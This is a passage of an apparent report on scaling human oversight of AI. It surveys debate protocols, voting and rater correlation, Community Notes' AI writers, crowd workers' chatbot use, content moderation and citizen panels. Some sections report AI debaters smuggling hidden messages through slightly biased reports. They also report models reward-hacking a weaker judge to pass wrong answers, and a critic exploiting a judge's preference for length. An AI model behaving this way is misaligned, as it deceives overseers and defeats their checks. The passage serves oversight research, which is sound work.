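*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol that covers the same class of problems and gives a guarantee for each individual question. In its example, Alice claims something that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and she says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so Alice must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of the ones she counts as support.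 If Bob draws one of the papers she counts as support at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of catching her.

With 99 papers, Alice would name 66 as support. If fewer than half of the 99 really supported the claim, she would be lying about at least 17 of those 66, or about 26%.

If she names only 50 of the 99, a single lie can create a false majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol rules out such claims by having Bob first calculate, at each step, how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately. This measure, called fractional block sensitivity, is equivalent to the ρ of prover-estimator debate. It is 4 when two thirds of the papers support the claim and 50 when 50 of the 99 do.

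Whether one paper is sound may also be hard to judge, so Alice can split that question into 99 further sub-claims, and split each of those again. Three levels of splitting produce 99³ = 970,299 small claims. Bob draws one sub-claim at each level, and a person judges the last one. If ρ is at most 4 at every level, the chance that this last claim is false is at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. The AIs would have to repeat the debate about 190 times to have a 95% chance of catching a false claim.

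| Method, three levels deep | Questions for the human judge | Work for the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks every small claim | 970,299 | None |
| The 2023 protocol | 1 | All 970,299 small claims |
| Li and colleagues, one run | 1 | 297 sub-claims, 99 per level |
| Li and colleagues, 190 runs | 190 | Up to 56,430 sub-claims |

The table assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. Alice has to answer the sub-claims correctly to win honestly. Bob has to understand how her argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, so an obfuscated argument gives Alice no advantage here.

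The saving grows with the size of the argument. With 99 sub-claims per step and ρ = 4, an argument with a thousand times as many small claims needs about eight times as many runs.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgment, without access to how that judgment is made. With d levels and a sensitivity of at least ρ at every step, reaching the right answer 95% of the time takes at least 0.9 × ρ^d queries. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 58 queries.

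This bound counts Bob's queries together with the judge's, so a person need not answer all 58 questions. For each of his queries, Bob predicts what a person would say. If he predicts well, he could presumably do the sampling himself and bring the judge one false claim. A person might then have to answer only one question, but the debate would rely more heavily on an AI's model of human judgment.

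Some of the claims that matter most to an overseer are fragile. "None of today's 4,000 decisions was a disaster" is false if a single decision was, so its sensitivity is 4,000, and a protocol with a limit of 4 would reject it. Alice would do better with the claim that at least 90% of refunds followed the shop's policy, if she says that 97% did. If the claim were false, she would be lying about at least 7 of every 97 refunds she says followed the policy, so each draw would have about a 1 in 14 chance of exposing her. The protocol is therefore weak at catching rare faults, as random sampling is. The 2023 protocol could handle the claim about disasters, because Bob would go through all 4,000 decisions himself, but he would have to recognise the disaster.

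Checking a conclusion that tolerates some errors may not require a second AI. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on having two equally able AIs, one of them truthful. They designed protocols in which a single AI proves to a judge that its work is correct. If the result would stay the same with up to 1% of the human answers it relies on wrong, checking it with one of these protocols takes on the order of 100 human answers, however long the computation is.

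### Misleading with true statements

These theorems are all about reaching the right verdict, but a debater who argues honestly for that verdict can still choose which true things to say. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater, Alice, correctly argues that it is and wins. From the evidence that would prove her case, she picks the items that also suggest the damage came from neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also forms an opinion about who is to blame, a question nobody examined.

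In their mathematical model, based on the 2023 protocol, Alice nudges every probability she reports slightly up or down, depending on the hidden message. If each nudge is small enough, Bob has no grounds to object and her chance of winning hardly changes. Over the debate, the information about the message grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the nudge's size, until the transcript reveals a large share of the message.

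As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to a series of reports that all lean the same way. Checking 100 rounds together can reveal a lean about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round. The judge then has more to check, so debate saves less human effort. The model measures how much information a transcript contains, not whether it changes anyone's mind, so the size of the practical danger is unknown.

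### What happens when people judge

The theorems assume that a person can reliably answer small questions. Experiments are needed to show whether real people can follow a debate and pick the right side.

In early tests, short debates about reading passages didn't make judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters who could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Khan and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in 2024, again with a hidden text. Their judges, both human and AI, became more accurate as the debaters got stronger, according to the summary in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*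 (Arnesen and colleagues, 2024).

Hiding a text from the judge makes debate easier than it would be in practice. The judge lacks only information, which a debater can supply by quoting the relevant passage. An overseer facing a more capable AI may have all the information and still not follow the reasoning. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and cites a 2024 study in which AI judges that had all the information sometimes did worse with a debate than when they answered directly.

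In Jiang and colleagues' own tests on expert-level questions, AI judges were right 49.2% of the time after a standard debate, and 62.1% of the time when the two AIs worked together to find the source of their disagreement and could change their minds. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the AIs are generally honest, and an overseer who could assume that would have less need for a debate.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Over 448 debate sessions, people judged more accurately than with a single AI adviser. The adviser reduced accuracy most when it contradicted what people already thought. In those sessions, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%, and from 65.5% to 52.6% among people with mainstream views.

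*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest of these experiments, which had 507 human decisions and no hidden text. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. People first chose between two statements about a subject. Some then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three arguments of up to 100 words, and chose again. Others questioned a single AI adviser instead. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

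| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 53 of 92 (57.6%) |
| Single adviser | 41 of 80 (51.3%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |

The improvement after a debate was statistically significant, unlike the change with a single adviser, but the result is modest. Guessing between two statements would be right half the time, and 53 out of 92 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 47% to 68%. About half of the judges had entered the study with a false belief about the subject, and the debate group started below 50%, so a debate that only left people unsure would have raised their score towards 50%. The difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

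People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, so an organisation could act on the confident verdicts and review the others further. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%.

AI judges gave mixed results. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The inconsistency is a problem for the plan to replace the human judge with an AI in most training debates, because an AI judge may not react to an argument as a person would.

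None of these human judges faced debaters who had trained for a long time against judges like them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested what such training does to an AI judge. They trained a model on mathematics problems, using rewards from a weaker model that acted as judge. When the stronger model submitted solutions without a critic, it soon learned to get wrong answers past the judge, and its real accuracy began to fall. With a second copy of the stronger model criticising each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

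This worked only because the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also cut off explanations that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead AIs to exploit the judge unless developers add similar restrictions. Human judges have weaknesses too, and nobody has shown which restrictions would protect them.

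### Do value questions divide into small claims?

The human experiments described above used questions with known answers. The shop owner also has to weigh conflicting values, for example when she decides whether a stricter refund policy is fair. Debate could help her with the facts behind that decision, including how many customers the policy would affect and what they would lose.

The remaining question is sometimes small enough to judge directly. If one sawmill saves $40,000 a year but is likely to have one more serious injury per decade, the judge can decide whether to accept that trade-off. Irving and colleagues' vacation debate works the same way. The traveller only has to say which of two places she prefers, after the AIs have raised relevant facts such as whether her passport would arrive in time.

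But the theorems also need a rule for combining the small answers into a large one, and in Li and colleagues' protocol everyone must agree on that rule before the debate starts. "Most papers support it" is such a rule. There is no obvious equivalent for weighing profit against fairness and the shop's reputation. Two owners could agree on every small claim about the refund policy and still reach opposite decisions because they weigh fairness differently, so an AI that supplies the weights makes much of the decision.

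Small value judgments can also add up to something a person would reject. Each time an AI asks, the shop owner might sincerely find it acceptable to shorten a 30-day refund period by one more day. After 30 such answers, the shop gives no refunds, even though the owner was never asked whether that would be acceptable.

Close decisions are also difficult because a slight change in one consideration can reverse the outcome, just as one paper can reverse the majority when 50 of 99 support a claim. A protocol that bans fragile claims would give no verdict in these cases, which are the ones where the owner most wants help. It would be sensible to send her these decisions whole, but that would not save her any attention.

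Debate might also favour the AIs' own opinions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro et al., 2025) reports its main finding in its title, based on debates before an AI judge over 145 scenarios without objectively correct answers. A persuasive debater can still lose a factual debate to one who quotes the right document, but there may be no such document for a question of fairness. If people respond as the AI judge did, and both debaters are copies of one model, the side that model prefers will tend to win even when a person is the judge.

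Kenton and colleagues list value judgments and trade-offs among the tasks that need a method like debate, but they tested it on mathematics. A test on values would need something to compare the verdicts with. Researchers could ask people to decide a question like the refund policy after several days of reading and discussion, and then see whether similar people reach the same decision after a ten-minute debate. They could also have the AIs switch sides. If the verdicts followed the more persuasive AI instead of the position, they would reflect the debaters' skill rather than the judges' values.

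## How much judgment do more overseers add?

Debate and other kinds of AI assistance are meant to get more out of each person's judgment, but the furniture shop owner could also bring in more people. Suppose she hires four reviewers who are as careful as she is, and each of the five can judge 40 decisions a day. They could split the work and judge 200 different decisions, or all judge the same 40 and vote. Splitting the work raises coverage, the share of AI work that somebody checks. Voting may raise accuracy, but each decision then takes five people's time.

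Review capacity grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers. If AI output doubles every six months, an organization that needs one reviewer today will need 1,024 in five years and about a million in ten. After sixteen and a half years it will need 8.6 billion, more than the world's population. In real teams, capacity grows somewhat more slowly than the number of reviewers, because new reviewers need training and somebody has to settle the cases on which reviewers disagree.

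### What a vote can add

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority is right. Suppose that n people, an odd number, each answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, and one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. If five people are each right 75% of the time, there is a 24% chance that all five are right, a 40% chance that exactly four are and a 26% chance that exactly three are. Together these give the majority a 90% chance of being right.

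According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if people judge independently and each is more than 50% likely to be right, the chance that the majority is right rises towards 100% as the group grows. If each is less than 50% likely to be right, a larger group does worse. For example, five people who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only 32% of the time.

The table shows the options for an organization with 15 independent reviewers, who each judge 40 cases a day and are right 75% of the time.

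| Reviewers per case | Cases judged per day | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 75% |
| 3 | 200 | 84% |
| 5 | 120 | 90% |
| 15 | 40 | 98% |

Each gain in accuracy from assigning more overseers to a decision means fewer decisions get reviewed, so it would make sense for one person to judge an ordinary refund and for several to vote on a sawmill contract.

### Why real votes add less

In the first round of Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, 475 people rated sentences, and each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, so the theorem predicts that the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The majority was actually right 80.6% of the time, which is less than the theorem predicts for even three independent raters.

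The vote also took much more time. Raters got through about 25 sentences an hour, so one rating took 2.4 minutes and a majority verdict took 13 minutes of rater time. An hour of rater time could produce 25 single-rater verdicts with 75% accuracy or fewer than five majority verdicts with 81%.

The gain is probably small partly because some sentences are harder to check than others. The theorem applies one value of p to every question, but the same average can come from very different mixes of easy and hard questions. In each of the made-up examples below, the average person is right 75% of the time.

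| Chance that one person is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of a huge crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 75% on every question | 90% | 100% |
| 95% on half the questions, 55% on the other half | 80% | 100% |
| 90% on three quarters, 30% on the rest | 78% | 75% |

In the second row, voting improves accuracy little on the easy questions, because people already get them right, and five votes are too few to give reliable answers to the hard ones. The last row includes misleading questions, which most people get wrong. A huge crowd voting on these gets every one wrong and is no more accurate overall than a single person.

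People can also share a source of error. Jain and colleagues' raters researched the sentences online, so several of them may have relied on the same mistaken page. We can't tell from the size of the gain how much of the shortfall came from shared sources and how much from uneven difficulty. Scoring may also have contributed a little, because the researchers counted tied votes as "inaccurate".

Statisticians have a formula for what correlated raters are worth. If ρ is the correlation between any two raters' errors, from 0 when the errors are unrelated to 1 when the raters always err together, then n raters are worth

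n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. The formula is exact for averages of numerical estimates and a rough guide for majority votes.

| Raters | Worth if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 25 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 |

Any number of reviewers is worth at most 1/ρ independent reviewers, which is 2.5 when ρ is 0.4. After the first few reviewers, the shop owner would gain more from lowering ρ than from adding people. She could hire people with different training, give them different sources and collect their answers before they talk to each other. Discussion can make people's errors more alike, although it can also supply facts that some of them lacked, as citizen panels are meant to do.

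An AI may be a more useful extra voter than another person if it makes different mistakes from the people already voting. Shi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with those of three-person committees and 0.60 with those of Google's Gemini. By the formula, the two AIs are worth 1.25 independent judges, while Sonnet and a human committee are worth 1.42. But AI help can also raise ρ among people, as in the insider-trading case, where every rater who saw Sonnet's candidate answers made the same mistake.

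### How Community Notes counts votes

Community Notes, on the social network X, is a real-world example of a crowd whose voting rule is meant to correct for shared errors. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm uses these ratings to determine whether everyone sees the note. The volunteers check posts rather than the decisions of AI agents, but they face a similar shortage of attention.

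A simple majority would let the larger political side win every dispute. The algorithm instead fits this equation to all the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is and f_u is the rater's viewpoint. For the note, f_n is how much its appeal depends on the rater's viewpoint, and i_n is the helpfulness that remains after the algorithm accounts for the other terms. X displays the note if i_n is high enough. The algorithm infers viewpoints from how people have rated other notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that these viewpoints correspond closely to the political left and right.

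Suppose 900 left-leaning raters all like a note and 100 right-leaning raters all dislike it. Its approval is 90%, but the algorithm attributes this to the raters' viewpoints and gives the note roughly the same score as one liked by half of each side. A note with 80% approval on both sides would score higher. People who usually disagree are less likely to share a mistake, so their agreement is better evidence.

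The rule can't filter out mistakes that both sides make, and it measures helpfulness instead of truth. Helpfulness and truth seem to go together fairly well, at least on medical questions. In a 2024 analysis of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, Allen and colleagues judged 97% of the notes they examined to be entirely accurate.

Agreement of this kind is rare. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) found that, over four years, 87.7% of notes never received a verdict and only 8.3% appeared under their posts. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues found that raters agreed on whether to publish just 11.5% of 1.8 million notes. Some of the rest had too few ratings, while others had many ratings, but only from one side.

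A verdict can also change. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between November 2022 and July 2024, and 30.2% of them later disappeared.

Most notes that do appear come late. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues report a median delay of 15.3 hours between a post and its first helpful note. The average is 65.7 hours because some notes take many days. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a similar median of 18.1 hours and a half-life of 6.25 hours for reposts. If reposting keeps halving at that pace, about 87% of a typical post's reposts happen before a note appears at 18.1 hours.

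### What changed when AI began writing notes

Until 2025, people wrote all the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both AI and people write notes but only people rate them. X opened the system to AI writers that September. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counts 93 AI notes in the first month and 8,109 in February 2026. By May, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the news site Indicator.

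Arora and colleagues found that people and AI together submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025. The total number of ratings hardly changed, so each note received 35% fewer on average.

Even so, the number of notes X displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes and built its most productive AI writer, the Community Writer. In June 2026 it produced 52% of displayed notes while using 22% of the ratings, so it produced almost four times as many displayed notes per rating as the other writers did.

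The R Street Institute found a similar advantage across all AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed one AI note for every 304 ratings that AI notes received, compared with one human note for every 908 ratings. At the institute's estimate of 1.5 minutes per rating, volunteers spent about 8 hours for each AI note displayed and 23 hours for each human note.

So a crowd with a nearly fixed amount of attention got much more done, but this was a one-time gain. If the number of misleading posts doubled every six months, an 86% increase in displayed notes would keep up for a little over five months.

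Part of the advantage comes from better writing. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all gave the AI notes higher marks on average. Yet X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. AI writers could not start on a post until enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and collected a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. This delay may explain why X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes despite their higher marks.

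The rest of the advantage comes from choosing which notes to show human raters. Over four weeks in June, the Community Writer's largest feed contained 682,889 posts that users had questioned in some way. A model that predicts which posts will get a helpful note discarded 83% of them. The system then drafted notes for about 77,000 posts and, after further AI checks, submitted notes on 8,981. Human raters judged the notes on 946 of these posts helpful. The Community Writer also deletes its notes when early ratings look bad, sometimes after only three ratings, although a note needs about ten to appear.

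This is AI routing on a large scale. Volunteers still make the final decision on every note that appears, but AI chooses most of what they get to rate. They can partly overcome this by writing their own notes on any post they choose. Among posts with a displayed note, 30% had no AI-written proposal.

People also bring judgment that the AI writers lack about whether a post needs a note. When raters marked an AI note as unhelpful, their most common reason, given in 50.6% of cases, was that the post didn't need one. The R Street Institute's examples of such notes include accurate corrections of jokes.

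It is harder to tell how well raters catch false AI notes. A high approval rate could mean the notes are good or that raters like confident prose with links. The Community Writer learned from past ratings what people find helpful, so it may also have learned which errors they overlook. Researchers could measure the correction rate by asking volunteers to rate a mix of true and deliberately false AI notes outside the live site.

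X has also tried using raters as editors. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a feature in which an experienced volunteer asks for a note, an AI drafts it, and raters suggest changes that the AI can include in a new version.

A crowd's verdict on one post can be reused on others that make the same claim. Arora and colleagues found that of 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X, at least 140 also appeared on Bluesky, another social network. They built a system that finds such posts and attaches the existing note, at an estimated cost of $151 per million posts scanned. People judged 186 of its matches and found that the note fitted the post in 72.6% of them. One human verdict could cover dozens of posts, but an AI selects those posts, and about a quarter of its matches are wrong. The matches are also hard for people to judge, since the two annotators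 at first disagreed on 26% of them.

### When the crowd asks a chatbot

Adding overseers adds human judgment only if they do the judging themselves. Paid online workers have a reason not to, because a chatbot can do many of their tasks and they usually earn the same either way. As early as 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers doing a summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, used AI for it.

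Newer estimates of chatbot use depend heavily on the platform. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave a five-minute survey to about 50 people each on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, another recruitment service. They tracked copying and pasting and asked people whether they had used AI. They suspected chatbot use by 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk group and 8% of the Prolific group. When they asked another Prolific group not to use AI, they detected no chatbot use. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce chatbot use, but 29.4% of the answers were then irrelevant or as short as "yes".

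AI agents may also be filling in surveys with no person involved, and estimates of how often this happens conflict. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents and found agents behind 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk but 1% or less on every other platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific funded that study and employs its lead author, and that outsiders can't check the detection tool because Prolific hasn't released it. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests, which 6% to 41% of participants failed, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

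*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44% of 155 researchers had noticed AI use in data they had collected from crowd workers.

Suppose a company pays five online reviewers to vote on each case, and some of them copy the same chatbot's answer. If at least three do, the majority verdict is always the chatbot's.

| Share of reviewers who copy the chatbot | Chance that it decides the vote alone |
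|---|---|
| 8% | 0.5% |
| 33% | 20% |
| 83.7% | 97% |

The company would see five human verdicts in every row. Using several different chatbots would help less than if their errors were independent, since Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlate at 0.60.

Surveys may exaggerate the risk, because respondents have little stake in their answers and writing them takes effort. The shop owner's employees might care more about getting refunds right, and she could watch them work. But their task would be repetitive, and an AI answer would always be available.

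### Fewer moderators for more content

Social media companies have more experience than anyone else in hiring people to check a growing volume of material. Their moderators enforce rules on content that people and AI systems post, but the companies are now employing fewer moderators.

TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the European Union in the first half of 2026, down 41% from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks (2026), a newsletter that summarised the company's official report. In the same six months, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads there, 94.1% of them without human review. To check every removal, each moderator would have had to review about 220 a day. If each could do four hours of attentive work a day, that would have allowed about a minute per removal and left no time for posts that stayed up.

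TikTok said that 97.6% of automated decisions in the second half of 2025 proved correct, according to Social Media Today. If that rate held, the systems still wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads in the first half of 2026. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reported in November that dismissed workers were fighting back.

Meta announced a similar change in March 2026. It planned to rely less on outside firms such as Accenture for content moderation and more on AI built on large language models (Bloomberg Government, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). Meta said that people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts (The Star, *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI*, 2026).

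Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. His headline applies the 90% to staff, but The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which relays the original Financial Times story, applies it to the review workload for certain kinds of content, with a target date of the end of the year.

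Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when they act against violating content and find 10% more real violations. But employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess", according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said the AI misses nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's report that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

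Both accounts could be true. An AI can have a lower average error rate because it does better on millions of plain cases, and still do worse on the few thousand that need local knowledge. A human reviewer would be most useful on those few thousand.

The people affected by decisions can also help check them. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. The 30% isn't the overall error rate, because people mostly appeal when they think a decision was wrong. Appeals let many more people check decisions at little cost to the platform, and the number of potential checkers grows with the number of decisions. But someone still has to judge each appeal, and users can object only to mistakes they notice. In the furniture shop, a customer will complain if the agents refuse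 a refund, but nobody will complain if the agents pay one twice.

### Dividing one question among many people

A crowd can also take on a question that is too big for any one member. Paul Christiano has proposed a method called amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into smaller ones and passes them to other people, who can split them again. Each person does a small piece of work and returns the answer to whoever asked, until the first person can combine the answers.

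Splitting questions into smaller ones extends what people can judge, but it takes a lot of their time. If each question splits into five, three levels deep, one answer takes 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 tasks. At 15 minutes each, that is 39 hours of work.

To make this affordable, Christiano proposes training an AI to imitate the answers that such a group produces. A person then answers harder questions with help from copies of that AI, and the AI learns to imitate the new combination. After several rounds, the AI should give the answer a vast tree of people would have reached, although only a few people did any work. In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the idea on tasks such as finding the shortest path through a network. They used a simple algorithm in place of the person, so the test did not show whether people can divide real questions this way.

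Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tried it with people. In one experiment, programmers worked on a problem for ten minutes each and left notes for the next person. In another, which Ought described in 2020, participants evaluated short arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument but neither the review nor the other steps. The group rejected some false claims because a step looked implausible. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

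Missing context probably explains some of that disagreement. "You won't forget this film" could be praise or a warning, depending on the sentences around it. Small errors also add up. If people judge each step of an argument correctly 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they will judge all ten steps of a ten-step argument correctly about 60% of the time.

Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI encountered a related problem in 2021, when they trained a model to summarise whole books. The model summarised short sections and then summarised those summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the book. The final summaries often read like lists of events. The researchers also noted that a detail can seem unimportant in its own section but matter later, as in a detective story.

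If an AI divides the work, people may have little to do. On Shi and colleagues' test of cultural knowledge, the AI answered 96% of the subtasks itself, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank for the person.

Suppose ten reviewers each read three pages of the shop's 30-page sawmill contract. Page 4 allows the mill to use subcontractors, which is normal. Page 28 exempts subcontractors from the safety rules, which may look harmless to someone who hasn't read page 4. All ten reviewers could approve their pages, and the shop would still sign a contract that lets the mill avoid the safety rules by subcontracting the work. The owner could ask an eleventh reviewer to read the whole contract for links between pages, but the shop would then depend on one person's understanding of all 30 pages.

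## Can AI help citizen panels deliberate at scale?

Each member of a citizen panel studies the whole question, whereas ten reviewers might divide a contract among themselves. Organisers use a panel to find out what ordinary people would think if they had time to learn about a question and listen to those who disagree. A poll records what people think when asked, and a crowd of reviewers produces separate verdicts to count. Panels are therefore most useful where values conflict, and less so on factual questions, where the jury theorem favours many independent votes.

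*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes how citizen panels usually work. Organisers invite a random sample of the population, then hold a second lottery so that the panel matches the population in age, gender and income. Members hear from experts before they discuss the issue. Some panels have only 15 members and last a day or two, but Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, put the usual size of a citizens' assembly at 50 to 200.

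### What one panel costs

In early 2024, 60 Belgians drawn by lot spent three weekends discussing how the European Union should develop AI. Belgium, which then held the presidency of the EU Council, presented their nine key messages in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). One of them calls for keeping a "human in the loop". At seven hours a day, 60 people meeting for six days would spend 2,520 hours in total, or 280 hours per message. In the same time, people could judge 25,200 of the furniture shop's decisions at six minutes each.

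France budgeted about €5.4 million for its 2019–20 climate convention, for 150 people to meet for seven three-day sessions. That is about €1,700 per person per day. Using that rate as a rough guide, the Belgian panel would have cost a little over €600,000, or nearly €70,000 per message.

Some of the messages leave most of the decision open. "AI must help people without replacing them", for example, doesn't settle whether the shop owner's agents may take over the work of a bookkeeper who is about to retire. Others are more specific, such as the suggestion that AI-generated art carry a label crediting the artists whose work it drew on.

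Organisers can also steer a panel through the speakers they invite and the questions they ask. For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) observed the Belgian panel and an earlier EU panel on virtual worlds. They argue that the organisers' framing led both panels to support existing policy, which large technology companies had already influenced. They call this "citizenwashing", where a panel makes a decision look publicly approved but has little chance to change it.

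Petit and Oleart accept that a panel may agree with existing policy for good reasons. The Belgian panel also criticised monopolies in AI development and warned that they could endanger democracy. Those views are hard to explain as a technology company's agenda. For a stronger test of steering, researchers could give two similar panels different speakers and briefing papers and compare their recommendations. The same test would be useful if an AI wrote the briefing.

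### Why panels suit rules better than cases

According to Petit and Oleart, the European Commission ran six citizen panels between 2022 and 2025, or about two a year. Another panel, on democratic resilience, ended in November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Citizens help shape the EU's long-term budget*, a panel on that budget met over three weekends between March and May 2025, and its members heard in February 2026 how the Commission was using their recommendations.

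Governments could run far more panels than this. If one in a hundred of the EU's roughly 360 million adults served each year, they could fill 60,000 panels of 60 people. But the furniture shop's agents make about 1.46 million decisions a year, so if each panel judged one decision, the panels could cover only about 4% of them.

A panel can achieve much more by setting a rule. Suppose a 60-person panel spends 2,520 hours on a refund policy that lasts two years and covers 1,000 refunds a day. That comes to about 12 seconds of human attention per refund, or 1.2 seconds if the number of refunds grows tenfold. As with the shop owner's standing rules, only cases the policy doesn't fit would need new decisions.

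Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give an example of the public helping to write a rule. The United States spent 20 years consulting patients, doctors and others about how to revise its system for allocating donated kidneys, including how to treat older patients fairly. The resulting formula weighs ten variables, and a computer can apply it to every kidney.

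### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a much faster method. They built an AI mediator at Google DeepMind and called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It usually works with groups of five people, who never talk to each other directly:

1. Each person takes five minutes to write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
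2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might agree on.
3. Another model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings to choose which drafts people will see.
5. People rank the chosen drafts, and the winner goes back to the group. In one of the experiments they saw four, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026).
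6. Each person writes a private critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, people rank those, and they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

A compromise can win the simulated election even if it is almost nobody's first choice. Suppose five people rank three drafts of a refund policy: "30 days", "60 days" and "30 days, but 60 for faulty goods". Two people want 30 days, two want 60, and all four rank the compromise second. The fifth ranks it first. The compromise wins because it beats each of the other drafts by three to two in head-to-head votes.

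If the fifth person prefers 30 days instead, three of the five rank that draft first and it wins every head-to-head vote. The election therefore doesn't protect a minority from a majority that won't compromise. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that designers could give minorities more weight by combining the rankings differently.

### What the experiments found

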